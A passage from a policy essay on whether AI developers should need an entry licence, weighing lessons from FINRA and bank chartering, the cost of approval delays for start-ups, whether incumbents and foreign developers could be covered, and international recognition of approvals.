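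An industry body could pay market salaries, but FINRA's record suggests it might enforce its rules too weakly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it did not apply the label to any firm. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms involved in securities cases, so it may not be neutral, but a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that FINRA's fines are too low.

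Thomas would give independent members a majority on the AI body's board, as FINRA does. That might be enough for routine supervision but not for admitting newcomers, because a representative of OpenAI or Google could still vote on whether to let a competitor operate. Thomas wants the government supervisor to set the membership threshold because established companies would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. The same reasoning suggests that the supervisor should also decide which developers to admit.

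The banking precedent is easiest to misread on the third premise. The OCC's experience shows that a public agency can learn to spot an implausible plan or an unqualified manager, but the OCC learned this by seeing thousands of banks. An AI regulator could catch gross failures from the start but would need years to become good at judging close cases.

### The price of keeping companies out

Lyons argues that established developers can afford government approval much more easily than start-ups can, so he was not surprised when Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. He does not doubt that Altman was sincere about safety. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a similar point about the rules that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis now propose. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated process.

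Thomas replies that taking part would cost very little compared with frontier-scale computing. He is discussing membership of an industry body, but he is surely right about licence application fees too. Waiting for a licence would cost more than applying for one. The company with $3 billion expects to spend $400 million over 18 months on everything except chips, or about $22 million a month. A six-month wait would cost it roughly $130 million even if it had not started paying for chips, and another $650 million or so if it had. Meanwhile, an established developer would keep selling its existing models.

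Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organizations, which would help with fees but not with lost time. A deadline for the regulator's decision would help more. Beier and MacCarthy want audits to count as approved after a set period, as happens in American merger review. For an entry licence, however, automatic approval would let an unfit company through whenever the regulator was short of staff. The OCC gives automatic approval only to banking groups with a good record. An AI regulator could instead have a firm deadline that it may extend once if it gives written reasons.

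Exempting start-ups altogether would protect competition better than any deadline, but it would rule out a real entry examination. Hassabis would exempt every company whose models fall short of the frontier, and Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.). A new company has no frontier model until it has trained one, so under Hassabis's exemption it would face no examination until afterwards.

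Whether the examination is worth its cost depends on how many applicants are unfit, how accurate the examiner is, and how the harm from one unfit company compares with the benefit from one fit company. Suppose 50 companies apply over several years. The examiner refuses 60 percent of the unfit ones, but also mistakenly refuses 10 percent of the fit ones. These are the average results:

| Unfit applicants | Unfit companies refused | Unfit companies licensed | Fit companies refused | Harm from one unfit company needed to break even |
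|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.7 times the benefit from a fit one |
| 5 of 50 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 of 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 8 times |

If an unfit developer might cause thousands of deaths, the licence could pass this test even when only one applicant in 50 is unfit. If the worst an unfit developer is likely to do is expose some customers' data, the licence could fail even when one in five is unfit. So disagreement about the fourth premise is often disagreement about the first. The table overstates the harm of mistaken refusals in one way, because a fit company that was refused could fix its application and try again. It leaves out the delay for everyone else and the unfit founders who would not bother to apply.

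Having fewer competitors might be an advantage. Hassabis describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is outpacing scientists' understanding of the technology. Another competitor, however careful, might make the others hurry. But this argument would justify rejecting every new developer, fit or unfit, and Hassabis heads a company that would benefit from less competition. If the race is the problem, the remedy should slow the companies already in it.

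That remedy has critics too. Constantin reports that in September Sacks accused developers who wanted to slow down together of asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Yet in July Sacks had praised Hassabis's standards body, which could also coordinate a slowdown. Thomas says his own version of the body would need an antitrust exception. Sacks may have liked the testing and disliked the coordination, but under either plan the same organization would handle both.

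Even without a licensing requirement, new developers may face government barriers to entry. Londoño dislikes formal approval of models but thinks the present system of private negotiation and sudden export controls is in some ways worse. A start-up's investors might prefer a published examination to the risk that officials will block its first model without warning. This favours a statute with clear rules, which could require an entry licence or something lighter.

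Banking experience partly supports the critics. Entry controls substantially reduced the number of new banks, and a regulator should expect a similar effect on AI developers. But the regulator can't use the bank studies to estimate the value of a sixth or seventh frontier developer, which might lower prices and improve research, or might mostly copy the first five.

### The leading developers already exist

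The most serious objection to an entry licence is that it would come too late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have the most capable models, and a licence for newcomers would not have prevented either of the OpenAI incidents described above. It would also protect the leaders from new competitors. A licence required only of newcomers would therefore harm competition the most while doing the least to improve safety.

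The obvious answer is to make existing companies apply too, and several proposals cover them in other ways. Under ControlAI's proposal, anyone starting a large enough training run would need a licence. Thomas's industry body would include every company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, plus any that officials believed had arranged their business to avoid the rules. The experts who advised California's governor want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent checks during training, development and deployment, and order an emergency shutdown if necessary. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators on these recommendations from January.

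The United States has licensed an existing industry before. In March 1933, during a wave of bank runs, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. National banks and other members of the Federal Reserve System could then reopen only with a licence from the Treasury Secretary, and state officials decided which other banks could reopen. Regulators let the banks they considered sound reopen within days, while thousands stayed shut longer or never reopened. The government should not shut down AI developers this way except in an emergency, because many businesses now depend on the leading models.

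A gentler approach would let existing developers keep running their current models but require each to obtain a licence before its next large training run. The regulator could give them a year's notice. Companies that were ready would lose little time, and the others would have a strong reason to fix their security.

A regulator probably wouldn't refuse OpenAI or Google a licence outright, since customers and perhaps the government would suffer. Banking offers a more credible penalty. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management and risk controls. The bank stayed open, but the limit lasted until June 2025. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer stay in business but forbid it to start a larger training run, or to use a new model in its own research, until the developer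 had corrected specific faults.

Including existing developers would strengthen other parts of the argument as well. An established developer has models to test, incidents to explain and managers with a record of past decisions, so an examiner can spot its unfitness more easily than a start-up's, and the case for examining it is stronger. Requiring a licence of everyone would also weaken the complaint that licensing protects the leading companies, although those companies could still afford the process more easily.

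### Developers abroad

Foreign developers are harder to include. Lawfare reports that in June, the day after the United States restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as available across borders. The restrictions gave customers a reason to choose GLM-5.2, though they did not prompt its development, since Z.ai must have trained it well before then. A strict American licence might also give customers a reason to choose foreign models.

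According to Claims Journal, Sacks suggested that Kimi K3 resulted from America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. That is hard to believe, because no federal law required such approval, the restrictions on American models had lasted only weeks, and Moonshot had presumably been working on its model for much longer. Kahn reports that observers suspected Moonshot of training on the answers of American models, or of obtaining advanced American chips despite export controls. If they were right, better security at American developers would have done more to slow Moonshot than lighter regulation.

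Thomas would use access to American customers as leverage over foreign developers. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the industry body had certified it. Foreign developers would have to meet the rules but would have no vote on them. For downloadable models, the government supervisor would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. A business using one would have to declare that it had not weakened the model's safeguards or made it more dangerous. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get an uncertified model, but he thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

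All of this only approves models, since the certificate would not cover who runs the foreign company or how well it guards its servers. It would also miss some of the most dangerous cases because, as Kahn points out, a government developing a model for its own military would not care about access to American customers.

As Thomas recounts, Google has proposed that, in the longer term, each country test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. Extending this to entry licences would be harder. The United States and China could both run the same test on a model and compare the results, but each would have to take the other's word that a laboratory's managers were honest and competent.
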